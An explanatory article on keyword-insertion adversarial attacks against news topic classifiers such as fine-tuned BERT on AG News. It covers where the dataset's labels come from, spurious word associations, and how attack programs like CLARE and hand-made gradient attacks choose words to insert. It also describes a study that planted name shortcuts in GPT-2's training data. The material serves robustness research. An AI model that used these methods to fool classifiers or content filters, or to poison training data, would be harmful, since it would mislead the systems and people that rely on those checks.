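# Keyword insertion against news topic classifiers, and whether it is a fair test of robustness

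## News topic classifiers and the insertion of one word

A news topic classifier assigns each news story to one of a fixed list of subjects, such as Business or Sports. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) reported that business stories repeatedly moved into the technology category when the word "online" was inserted. They counted the new answers as misclassifications, which assumes that a business story with "online" added is still a business story.

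They came across this while examining the successful edits made by three existing attack programs, which edit a text step by step until a classifier's answer changes. On news stories, between 17% and 39% of those edits changed only one word, depending on the program. On film reviews, the range was 49% to 67%. Many of the altered texts shared the same word at different positions. They give "online" as an example in their introduction but don't report how many stories it caused to be reclassified. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, quotes the senior author, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, as finding a one-word change "most of the time". One-word changes made up most of the successful edits for two of the three programs on film reviews and for none of them on news.

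Xu and colleagues then built their own attack, which replaces one word with another. Keyword insertion instead adds a word or short phrase typical of another category and leaves the existing words in place. The "online" remark is about insertion, while the success rates they measured for their own attack are about replacement. The distinction matters because only replacement takes a word away from the reader.

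News topic classifiers help readers find articles of interest and cope with the volume of news, according to the survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025). This is a modest use, and much of the interest in classifiers' failures comes from other applications. Companies now place text classifiers between a chatbot and its users, for instance to stop a bank's chatbot from giving financial advice, and Xu and colleagues motivate their work with such cases. News stories are convenient for studying the weakness because the data are public and anyone can judge whether a story is about sport.

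### How a classifier reads and answers

Most of the experiments on keyword insertion use fine-tuned models from before 2025, and many of those build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. BERT then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the rest of the text. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained and then attacked a classifier in which a small neural network produces the answer from the vector of the first token, the marker, so that one vector has to contain everything the classifier uses from the story.

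With four categories, the network produces four scores, $z_1$ to $z_4$. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into one probability per category:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

Suppose the scores for a story are 1 for World, 0 for Sports, 3 for Business and 2 for Sci/Tech. The probabilities are then about 0.09, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.24, so the classifier predicts Business, which has the highest. The four probabilities always add up to 1. The classifier predicts a single category even when a story fits two categories equally well or fits none of them.

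Fine-tuning trains the network to produce useful scores. It starts from BERT as released, with about 110 million parameters that Google had already fitted by having the model predict hidden words in a large body of text. Training then continues on labelled news stories. For each story, the training program computes a loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the labelled category $y$. In the example above, if the label is Business, the loss is 0.44; had the classifier given Business a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01. After each batch of stories, the program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Xu and colleagues did this for 20,000 batches of 32 stories, a little more than five passes through the training data. Their BERT classifier then gave the labelled category for 93.7% of the test stories. The one that Li and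 colleagues trained reached 95.0%.

This procedure gives the network the label "Business" only as a number, without a definition. The category is therefore whatever the stories with that number have in common, including any incidental habits of vocabulary.

A general-purpose language model can also classify news by topic from instructions, with or without a few examples. A prompt in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the four topics, with instructions to choose the one that fits the article, or the closest one if unsure. Because the categories are given as words, the model can draw on the ordinary meaning of "Business". This difference from a fine-tuned BERT is one reason not to apply attack figures for BERT to current language models without testing them. The prompt still doesn't define the boundary between Business and Sci/Tech.

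### AG News and where its labels come from

The usual test dataset is AG News, a collection of English-language news items in four categories: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, or 30,000 and 1,900 per category. Researchers still use it. *ISBC* (November 2026), a paper on compressing text representations, uses all 127,600 items.

Each AG News item joins a headline to a short description of the story, though papers on attacks often call the items headlines. Xu and colleagues put the average length at 43 words and Li and colleagues at 46. One item opens with the headline "Oil and Economy Cloud Stocks' Outlook" and follows it with a Reuters sentence about crude prices, company earnings and the stock market in the coming week. Its label is Business, which several separate details in the text support.

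The gold label is the category recorded in the dataset. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), who built AG News for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, took the categories from an existing corpus, although the term "gold label" suggests that somebody checked them. They downloaded the corpus of 496,835 news articles, kept the four largest categories, and used only the title and description of each article. For a Chinese news dataset in the same paper, they created the labels by sorting the articles' web domains by hand.

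What they found came from ComeToMyHead, an academic news search engine at the University of Pisa. *The Anatomy of a News Search Engine* (Gulli, 2005) describes how the engine, there called Velthune, sorted its articles. *Ranking a Stream of News* (Del Corso, Gullí and Romani, 2005) gives the same web address for ComeToMyHead, so the two names almost certainly refer to one system or two versions of it. The engine collected stories from about 2,000 sources. Publishers had assigned categories by hand to a "relatively large" part of these stories, and the engine used that part to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that scores a category by how common the text's words are among earlier stories in that category. The classifier then assigned categories to stories that arrived without one.

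The gold labels in AG News are therefore very likely a mixture of sections assigned by some 2,000 publishers, each using its own criteria, and the output of a word-counting program from 2004 or 2005. If the older program put a story under Sci/Tech because of a word like "online", then a BERT classifier that relies on "online" is reproducing its training labels, and its answer will count as correct on the test set, which comes from the same source. How much of the dataset this affects is unknown. The University of Pisa's *AG corpus of news articles* page lists a category among the fields of each record, but no field for who or what chose it. The table's key combines source, web address and category, so the same article could appear twice under two categories.

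Gulli lists twelve categories, which mix subjects such as Entertainment and Health with places such as Europe and U.S., and also include Top News, which is based on prominence. "World" is a place category, so a merger between two foreign companies could reasonably go under World or Business. The dataset kept four of the twelve names but does not explain where the boundaries between them lie. Hugging Face's *AG's News Topic Classification Dataset* page, which reproduces the original description of the data, gives only the names. Hugging Face's widely used *Dataset Card for "ag_news"* leaves the entries for the annotation process and the annotators' identity blank.

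Business and Sci/Tech are the hardest pair to separate. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) grouped the items by similarity of content and found that World and Sports formed distinct clusters, while Business and Sci/Tech overlapped substantially. Inserting "online" moved stories between these same two categories, where readers often disagree with the gold labels even when the text is unedited.

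### What makes an altered text an adversarial example

In its basic form the definition has two parts. An altered text is an adversarial example if the classifier's prediction changes and the right answer does not. Write $f(x)$ for the category that the classifier predicts for a text $x$, and $c(x)$ for the correct category, meaning the one that competent readers, applying the stated category definitions, would give the text as it now reads. Start from a text that the classifier gets right, so that $f(x) = c(x)$. The altered version $x'$ is then an adversarial example when

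$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') = c(x).$$

Li and colleagues state nearly the same thing: the edit should trigger an error while human predictions on the text stay the same.

The idea came into language research from work on images, where the condition on $c$ is easy to meet. An attacker can shift every pixel by an amount that people barely notice, and the picture still shows the same thing. But as Li and colleagues point out, readers are more likely to notice a changed word than a changed pixel, and a word they notice may alter what they take the story to be about.

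One run of the classifier shows whether the prediction changed, but people have to read the text to judge whether the correct category stayed the same. The dispute over keyword insertion is almost entirely about this second condition. An attack program tries too many candidate edits for people to read them all, so it uses a substitute for human judgment. Li and colleagues require the two texts to score above a threshold on a computed measure of similarity, while Xu and colleagues require similarity and fluency. Neither requirement tests whether the topic changed. Adding one word to a forty-word text usually leaves the similarity score high, whether or not the correct category changes.

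The gold label is a second substitute, used in practice for the correct category of the original text. An example from Li and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The headline begins "TECH BUZZ" and reports that Yahoo and Adobe are joining forces on web services, but the gold label is Business. When their program replaced "services" with "Explorer" in the headline, the prediction changed to Sci/Tech and the edit counted as a success. Many readers would have chosen Sci/Tech for the original, so in their view the edit improved a doubtful prediction.

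### Three invented headlines

The effect of a single word is easier to see in a short headline than in a real news item, which carries a lot of detail. The examples below add a word to the headline "Union rejects new contract offer", whose correct category is Business, in three different ways. All of these texts are invented, and none comes from a dataset or from the output of an attack.

| Variant | Invented text | Added word | Category the word suggests |
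|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Union rejects new contract offer football | football | Sports |
| (b) | Union rejects new online contract offer | online | Sci/Tech |
| (c) | Players' union rejects new contract offer | Players' | Sports |

In variant (a), the word "football" has no grammatical connection to the rest of the sentence. A reader would probably take it for a typing error or a stray tag from a web page, and still think the story is about a labour dispute. The reader could take the word as a hint that the dispute is in football, but little in the sentence supports that.

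The word in variant (b) fits the grammar and adds a vague fact. The employer may have made the offer through a website, or the contract may cover online work. Either way, a union is still turning down an employer's terms. Variant (b) is an invented example of the kind of edit that Xu and colleagues noticed.

Variant (c) changes who is in dispute. "Players' union" most naturally means a union of professional athletes, and many newspapers would run the story in the sports section, though it is still about pay and contracts. If a classifier's prediction changes from Business to Sports here, it is debatable whether the change is an error, whereas in variant (a) the error is fairly clear. An attack program that checks only whether the prediction changed and how similar the texts are could accept both variants.

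The headlines exaggerate the added word's weight, because it makes up a sixth of each variant but only about one part in 44 of an average AG News item. The description in a full item would normally name the employer or the league, and readers would rely on that more than on the added word. The variants are useful for studying how a word affects a text's meaning, but they are a poor guide to how often it would change a reader's judgment of a real item's topic.

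## Why one word can change the predicted category

One word can change the prediction of even a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight for each category. For each category, the classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, and it predicts the category with the highest total. The table shows this calculation, with invented weights, for the headline "Union rejects new contract offer" and for variant (b), which adds "online".

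| Word | Weight for Business | Weight for Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| rejects | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| new | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| contract | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| offer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total without "online"** | **2.0** | **0.4** |
| online | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| **Total with "online"** | **1.9** | **2.6** |

With two categories, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two totals, $s_B$ for Business and $s_T$ for Sci/Tech:

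$$p_{\text{Business}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_T)}}$$

The original five words favour Business by 1.6, which gives it a probability of 83%. Adding "online" doesn't change their contribution, but the new word favours Sci/Tech by 2.3. Business now trails by 0.7 and its probability falls to 33%, so the prediction changes to Sci/Tech.

Longer texts are usually harder to flip. A full news item with several business terms might favour Business by 4.0, which gives a probability of 98%. Adding "online" would lower that to 85%, so the prediction would still be Business. One-word changes should therefore succeed mainly where the top category's lead is small or the added word's weight is unusually large. This classifier ignores word order, so "online" has the same effect at any position.

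### Weights from word counts

Naive Bayes, the method that the news engine behind AG News used to sort stories, takes its weights directly from counts. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, describe the calculation. A word's weight for a category is the logarithm of its frequency in that category's training texts. What matters for the choice between two categories is the difference between the two weights, which is the logarithm of a ratio:

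$$\delta_w = \log\frac{\hat p(w \mid \text{Sci/Tech})}{\hat p(w \mid \text{Business})}$$

This is a log-odds weight, because adding the word multiplies the odds of Sci/Tech against Business by $e^{\delta_w}$. Suppose "online" appears in 900 Sci/Tech training items and 90 Business items, out of 30,000 in each category (these counts are invented too). The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.3, which is the shift in the table. The original headline has odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of Business. Multiplying the odds of Sci/Tech by 10 makes them about 2 to 1 in favour of Sci/Tech.

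Xu and colleagues use a similar measure to list words typical of other categories. A word qualifies if its log frequency is more than 1 higher in another category, meaning it is more than 2.7 times as frequent there. With the invented counts, "online" qualifies easily.

This kind of weight is an average over all the stories that contain the word, and it can be badly wrong for a particular story. Suppose 840 of the 900 Sci/Tech stories with "online" also mention software, browsers or the web, while only 30 of the 90 Business stories do. That leaves 60 stories in each category where "online" is the only technology word. In those stories the word favors neither category, yet naive Bayes still multiplies the odds of Sci/Tech by 10. When the other technology words are present, naive Bayes counts largely the same evidence several times.

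Other methods fit all the weights together, which reduces the double counting. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) uses one of them, logistic regression, on film reviews. The words with positive weights include "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg". Only the first two express an opinion of the film, but all four help to predict the labels, so the fitted weights do not separate the opinion words from the others.

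The training method can also affect which words a classifier relies on, even when the test score changes little. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) compares ways of training a classifier that learns logical rules about which words are present. On AG News, one method gave "nasdaq" the highest importance for Sci/Tech and "nasa" a negative importance. For Business, it favoured "najaf", "falluja" and "mosque", and gave "economy" and "treasury" negative importance. Its accuracy was only slightly below that of a method with far more sensible words. Each score summarises many rules, so a negative score for "nasa" need not mean that adding "nasa" to a story always counts against Sci/Tech. Still, a good test score is weak evidence that a classifier uses the words a reader would use.

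### Associations that arise by chance

Some words become associated with an unrelated category by chance. If a word occurs ten times in the training data, and each occurrence is independently as likely to be in Business as in Sci/Tech, the chance that at least eight of the ten are in Sci/Tech is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. Even an 8-to-2 split exceeds Xu and colleagues' threshold of 2.7. A vocabulary with 10,000 such words would contain about 550 that look typical of Sci/Tech, and as many that look typical of Business.

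Kuleshov and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two categories. Let $V$ be the number of words that are equally frequent in both, $p$ an upper limit on how frequent each of them is, and $D$ the total number of words in the training texts. They count a word as spurious if its log-odds weight exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

$$V\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right),$$

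where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For the 10,000 words above, with $\gamma = 1$ and ten expected occurrences each, $\sigma$ is about 0.32 and the bound is about 8. That is far below 550 because the formula uses only a quarter of the variance that the proof derives for two categories of equal size. The bound is very cautious, but it is above zero for any finite dataset and it grows in proportion to the vocabulary.

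The same formula shows that $\sigma$ shrinks as a word becomes more frequent, so a word with 990 occurrences would almost never split 10 to 1 by chance. If "online" is anything like that common, its association must have a systematic cause, either in what technology stories are about or in how the publishers and the old sorting program assigned the labels. Chance associations mostly affect rare words, such as surnames and product numbers. Real news probably produces more of these associations than the coin-toss model predicts, because a name often occurs several times in one story, so ten occurrences may come from only three stories.

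Kuleshov and colleagues also calculate how many such words an attacker must add. They essentially divide the current category's lead by the strength of the strongest accidental association and round up. If the lead is 1.6 and the word's strength is 2.3, one insertion is enough; a lead of 4.0 would take two words of that strength. The calculation is exact for classifiers that add up weights. For neural networks, they have to assume that an associated word raises the score by at least a fixed amount.

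### What changes in a transformer

BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network in which each layer recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, using components called attention heads. A word therefore has no fixed weight, and the vector for "online" can differ between "online contract offer" and "online search service". In principle, a fine-tuned BERT can learn that "online" is weak evidence of the topic when it appears next to "union" and "contract".

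*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) traces words through the layers of a BERT classifier for film reviews. At layer 8, most uses of "like" leaned towards neither label. By layer 11, phrases such as "if you like" had formed a positive group, separate from "feels like" and "looks like". The word "care", which occurred in 191 negative and 100 positive samples, often in phrases such as "who cares", contributed mostly to negative predictions. The classifier used context, but it also picked up the uneven frequency of "care" across the two labels.

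Ordinary fine-tuning does not prevent this. The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled category, so a classifier that relies on two or three words does as well in training as one that uses the whole story, if both give the label a high probability. In the invented counts, only 120 of the 60,000 Business and Sci/Tech items contain "online" without other technology words. Only these items can teach the classifier how strongly "online" predicts a category by itself, and getting them right would lower the average loss very little.

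*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) argues that fine-tuned classifiers rely too much on a few keywords, and proposes a training method to reduce this. If most training texts on the company Apple contain "Apple", a classifier may assign "I ate an apple this morning" to the same topic. *KATG* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2022) calls the general problem keyword bias. The classifier learns strong statistical links between certain words and categories, then judges texts by those links instead of by their meaning. In the paper's example from product reviews, "Iphone4s" and "Blackberry" are more common in negative reviews, so a classifier labels a review containing both words negative, although the writer calls the phone amazing.

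To find biased words, Shen and colleagues look for nouns that have little influence on the classifier's score in the texts where they occur. From these they pick the 50 whose frequencies differ most between two categories. Filtering by influence should exclude many obvious topic words, but a noun with little influence on the classifier may still help a reader identify the topic. Shen and colleagues suggest that keyword bias is probably why many different attacks succeed. Their experiments, which include AG News, test a way of retraining classifiers and do not isolate keyword bias as the cause.

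An experiment with a planted association provides more direct evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained the language model GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews. They placed one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 70% with the original actors' names to 33% with the "positive" actor's name in their place. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with the misleading name.

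Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-2. They ran the same review with the planted name and with a random name, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the answer. An early layer retrieved features associated with the name, and a few attention heads in late layers carried this information to the position where GPT-2 produces its answer. Copying only the values along this route reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. The researchers describe the result as a premature decision, because these heads push the output towards a label before the model has processed the whole text. A planted name is a clearer signal than most words in real news, so the experiment shows how a transformer can depend on one word but not how often it does.

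*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) examined a fine-tuned BERT's 475 test errors on AG News and grouped those that seemed to have the same cause. One group had 45 Business items that BERT had assigned to World, including stories about sales at the British grocer Tesco and a strike threat by cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. The paper suggests that BERT may have treated any country name as a sign of World news. That is plausible, but nobody removed the country names to see whether the predictions changed. Another story in the group, about Nigeria's Senate approving a claim against Shell, could reasonably go under World anyway.

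Removing the suspected word is the right test, because a word can be strongly associated with a category in the data without the classifier using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran such tests on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten surface patterns associated with particular labels, then had a language model rewrite the texts to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, relied on six. Neither model relied on one pattern that multiplied the odds of its label by about 10 in the data.

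All these experiments used models from 2018 to 2020. A current language model that classifies from instructions has not been fine-tuned on the AG News labels, so accidental associations in that dataset can affect it only if the dataset was part of its training text. It could still have learned from other text to associate "online" with technology.

### Should single words carry information at all?

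Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which, for every word $x_i$, the probability $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the same for all labels $y$. In AG News, each of the four categories would then have a probability of one quarter given any single word.

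Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is more common in positive reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people use the word in reviews, and a classifier can use it without understanding how words combine, so a test of understanding should remove the correlation.

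They also explain why real datasets don't meet this standard. Suppose "amazing" is equally common under two labels, positive and negative, but the data collectors discard a proportion $r$ of the negative examples that contain it. Positive examples then make up $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with "amazing", or two thirds if half the negative ones are discarded. Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it, whereas a larger sample does shrink the imbalance that any particular word has by chance.

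Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up such biases by giving an inference classifier one-word inputs. On average, a label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with it than for weakly associated words. With a much smaller training set, the difference was about 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in context.

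The claim that no single word should be evidence for a label is stronger than the claim that no word should settle the label by itself. The weaker claim is sensible for news topics, since "quarterback" can appear in a Business story about a player's bankruptcy. The stronger claim would require "quarterback" to be equally common in World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech stories. No real collection of news has that balance, and a classifier that learned nothing from the word would be worse at identifying topics. A story's topic is largely what its words refer to, so a word that names a position in American football is real evidence that the story is about sport. In an inference task, by contrast, the word "not" is little evidence for any label until one knows what both sentences mean.

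Gardner and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is an accurate sentiment classifier, but object to relying on it when the goal is to test linguistic competence. Sorting news for readers is a practical goal like the first. Their statistical test also cannot separate evidence from shortcuts. With the invented counts, 900 of the 990 items with "online" are Sci/Tech, about 26 standard errors from an even split, but a term like "quarterback", which is good evidence of a sports story, would also have a very high score.

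Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing", where both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. But his example has a second label, the thing under review, and "pizza" is the word that matters for it. The same word can therefore be a shortcut in one task and evidence in another. Eisenstein concludes that the two cannot be distinguished by word counts alone and that one needs knowledge of the task, which the keyword insertion test lacks.

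Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that readers too rely on default meanings when a text leaves things out, as headlines usually do. Removing every correlation between single words and labels would discard knowledge of these defaults. Some shortcuts would also remain, because pairs of words can still correlate with a label, and balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

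The objection refutes the claim that topic words should carry no information, but it does not justify whatever weight a classifier gives them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar point about words like "not". A good classifier has to use them, and this becomes a fault only when it ignores the other words that the label depends on. They consider the probability that changing a word would change the correct label and the probability that adding it would produce that label, and call the word irrelevant if both are low. That works less well for topics, because a news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic. A long match report is still a sports story without the word "quarterback", and adding the word to a long company report usually leaves the topic the same. Both probabilities are therefore low, even though the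 word is clearly relevant. For topics, the important question is how much a word should count alongside everything else in the text.

### Good evidence, overweighted evidence and accidents

Some words are good evidence of a headline's topic and deserve a large weight, such as "quarterback", or "Players'" in headline (c), "Players' union rejects new contract offer". If adding a word like this changes the prediction, the classifier may be responding correctly to new information.

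"Online" in headline (b) is weak evidence for Sci/Tech. A reader who saw only that word might well guess that category, but it should count for little in a story about a union and a contract. The classifier still gives it the weight learned from stories about software and the web. Country names in the Tesco and cocoa stories are probably a real example of the same problem. A foreign country is a reasonable hint of World news unless the rest of the story is about sales or wages. Such weights can also go out of date. A company doing something online was more likely to be technology news in about 2004, when the news engine collected its stories, than it is now.

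An accidental association has no such connection. Suppose the surname "Hartley" occurred nine times in Sci/Tech items and once in Business items. Its log-odds weight would be 2.2, enough to move "Union rejects new Hartley contract offer" to Sci/Tech, although a reader who has never heard of Hartley could learn nothing about the topic from the name. Among 10,000 words that each occur ten times, about 100 would be at least this lopsided towards Sci/Tech by chance. Many practical systems shrink the weights of rare words, which makes such errors less common.

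Whether a weight is too large also depends on which category counts as correct. A large weight for "online" may help a classifier predict the gold labels well, and be too large only if the correct category is the one readers would choose.

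## How attacks choose the word and its position

With the invented word weights for "Union rejects new contract offer", an attacker would only need to look up the word with the largest shift towards Sci/Tech. A neural network has no such list of word weights, so an attack program has to estimate the effect of each candidate word at each position.

An attack can choose the word and its position by trial, submitting altered texts and recording how the classifier's probabilities change. If it has access to the network's parameters, it can also use gradients, which give the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A program can compute the gradient for a whole text with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses gradients and black-box if it uses only the classifier's output.

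An average AG News item has 44 places to insert a word, and BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so an exhaustive search would have to test about 1.3 million one-word insertions per story. The methods below differ mainly in how they reduce this number.

### Typical phrases in encyclopedia entries

*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) described an early attack method that includes insertion. Its main target was a network that processes text character by character, designed by Zhang and colleagues, who also built AG News. Liang's group trained the network on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories such as Company, Building and Film, so the results don't cover news.

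"Deep Text Classification Can Be Fooled" first tries a method from image research that shifts every input number slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Applied to characters, this method turns a description of a Suzuki motorcycle into an unreadable string. The paper then uses the loss gradients to find phrases to insert. In each training text, it marks the 50 characters with the largest gradients. A word with at least three marked characters counts as "hot", and adjacent hot words form a hot phrase. The hot phrases that appear most often in a category's training texts become the candidates for insertion.

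For Building, the top four were "historic", "building", "church" and "Register", probably because many entries describe buildings on the US National Register of Historic Places. The top ten also included "is a" and "is", which have nothing to do with buildings.

Liang and colleagues chose the position by applying the same calculation to the text under attack. It identifies the phrases that contribute most to the current category, which are the places to edit. In the entry for the Uganda Securities Exchange, one such phrase began with "principal stock exchange", and they put "historic" directly in front of it. The network assigned the original to Company with a probability of 99.7% and the new version to Building with 88.6%.

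These two figures can be compared with the log-odds weights of a simple classifier. Building had a probability of at most about 0.3% before the edit, and Company had at most about 11.4% after it. The word therefore multiplied the odds of Building against Company by more than 2,000, whereas "online" in the invented example multiplied the odds of Sci/Tech by 10. One adjective outweighed the rest of the entry, which still described the exchange's regulator, its first listing and the start of trading.

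The group also found influential words without using gradients. They replaced each word of a text in turn with blank spaces of the same length and recorded the classifier's new probabilities. An entry about a British television series started at 95.5% for Film. Blanking out "television" lowered this to 53.3%, and blanking out "British" to 68.6%. They repeated this on the training texts and collected the most influential word from each to make a list of typical words for every category. About 80% of the phrases found this way matched those found with gradients. This method still requires the classifier's probabilities and its training texts, which an outsider may not have.

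Several typical words in a row would look odd, so Liang and colleagues sometimes put them in a factual statement. They added to an entry about a Korean pop record that the record company was an entertainment company founded in Seoul in 1996. This true statement moved the entry from Album (99.9%) to Company (94.0%). When they found no suitable fact, they invented one. An entry about a light aircraft moved from Means of Transportation (99.9%) to Film (90.2%) after they added that the plane had appeared in a romantic movie by Cameron Crowe. They rejected inventions that a web search could disprove.

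The researchers did all this by hand, which took about 15 minutes per text. Their systematic test on DBpedia covered 26 altered texts and did not measure a success rate over a test set. On average, each text needed 2.5 inserted phrases, one modified phrase and 0.6 removals. Only six of the 26 used insertion alone, and only two of those used a single phrase. The "historic" example shows that one word can be enough, but it was unusual even among hand-edited texts.

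### Letting a language model propose the word

CLARE, the attack program that Li and colleagues published in 2020, automates the choice. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. At each position it considers replacing a word, merging two neighbouring words into one, or inserting a new word. An insertion has four steps:

1. The program puts a mask, a marker for a missing word, into the gap.
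2. A language model trained to fill such gaps gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the program keeps the words above a threshold.
3. The program discards any word that would make the new text too dissimilar to the original, according to a computed similarity score.
4. It tries each remaining word on the classifier and selects the one that leaves the gold label with the lowest probability.

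If $Z$ is the set of words that survive the two filters, $\tilde{x}_{z}$ the text with $z$ in the gap, and $y$ the gold label, the selected word is

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \in Z} \; p(y \mid \tilde{x}_{z}).$$

The table shows these steps for the headline "Union rejects new ___ contract offer". The candidate words and numbers are invented. With no word inserted, the classifier assigns Business a probability of 83%.

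| Candidate | Fits the gap | Similar enough | Probability of Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | yes | yes | 88% |
| football | yes | yes | 41% |
| online | yes | yes | 33% |
| quantum | no | yes | 12% |

The program would select "online". "Quantum" lowers the probability further, but the language model assigns it too low a probability in this gap. If "online" were not available, the program would take "football", which suggests to the reader that the dispute is in sport. The four steps do not distinguish words like "football" from words like "online".

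The same scores determine the position. CLARE finds the best edit for every position in the original text and ranks these edits by how much each lowers the gold label's probability. It applies the top edit, then the next, until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit. It allows only one edit per position, so it can't, for example, merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace that with "Boston".

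CLARE succeeded against a fine-tuned BERT on 79.1% of 1,000 AG News items. The successful attacks changed 6.1% of the tokens on average, or about three in an item of average length. When Li and colleagues limited CLARE to one type of edit at a time, insertion succeeded on 68.1% of the items, replacement on 66.7%, and merging on 47.2%.

The 68.1% figure is informative about keyword insertion because those attacks kept every original word. But they changed 7.2% of the tokens, so a typical success needed about three inserted words. The program also wasn't restricted to words typical of another category, so some of the insertions may have worked for other reasons.

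An attack's success rate depends heavily on its filters as well as on the classifier. When Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that a word fit the gap, and drew 200 random candidates instead, success rose from 79.1% to 95.7%. The texts also became much less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, nearly doubled from 86 to 163. Removing the similarity requirement raised success only to 82.4%. Much of the classifier's apparent robustness to the original attack came from the limits on the attacker.

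Nouns made up 64% of the words that CLARE replaced, and about 48% of its insertions went into noun phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that topic classifiers rely heavily on characteristic nouns. A noun phrase can take another noun and stay grammatical, so it is a natural place to insert a topic word. In a story about the resignation of the US government's cybersecurity chief, for example, the candidates for insertion between "cybersecurity" and "chief" included "technology", "defense", "intelligence" and "program".

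Some successful attacks don't look natural at all. One news item reported a 3–0 baseball win by the San Diego Padres over the Los Angeles Dodgers. CLARE replaced "LOS ANGELES" at the start of the report with "Milwaukee NEXT", and BERT's label changed from Sports to World, even though the report still described hits, innings and a home run.

BAE, another program from 2020, also uses a language model to insert words. According to Li and colleagues, it inserts them only next to a word that it replaces, while CLARE can insert them anywhere. BAE also selects positions before it considers which words could go there, so it can miss a position where the existing words matter little but a new word would have a large effect. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, BAE succeeded on 19.3% of AG News texts and CLARE on 84.4%. The two programs differ in several other ways, so the gap does not measure the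 benefit of being able to insert words anywhere.

### Measuring what a word can do to every text

Xu and colleagues approached the problem from the side of the word. Instead of searching for the best edit to one text, they asked how many texts a given word can flip. They call this the word's single-word flip capability, $\kappa$ (kappa). Let $D^+$ be the set of texts that the classifier gets right, and $S(x,w)$ the set of versions of a text $x$ in which the word $w$ has replaced one of the original words. Then

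$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{number of texts in } D^+ \text{ with some } x' \in S(x,w) \text{ such that } f(x') \neq y}{\text{number of texts in } D^+}.$$

A word gets credit for a text if the prediction changes at any position, even if it stays the same at all the others.

The second measure, $\rho$ (rho), describes the classifier. It is the share of text-word pairs, with texts from $D^+$ and words from the vocabulary $V$, in which the word cannot flip the text at any position. Suppose there are four texts and three words. If "online" flips two texts, "football" flips one and "the" flips none, their flip capabilities are 50%, 25% and 0%. The word cannot flip the text in nine of the twelve pairs, so $\rho$ is 75%.

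The two measures are related by

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w),$$

or one minus the average flip capability. To prove this, write the results as a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, and enter 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The share of zeros is $\rho$, so the share of ones is $1-\rho$. Each column's average is the $\kappa$ of its word. Since all columns have the same length, the average of the column averages is the share of ones in the whole table. In the small example, the average of 50%, 25% and 0% is 25%, which leaves 75%.

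Filling in the real table for an average text takes about 1.3 million runs of the classifier, because the text has 43 words to replace and 30,000 possible replacements for each. Xu and colleagues did this by brute force for BERT on AG News, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor, or 12 minutes per text.

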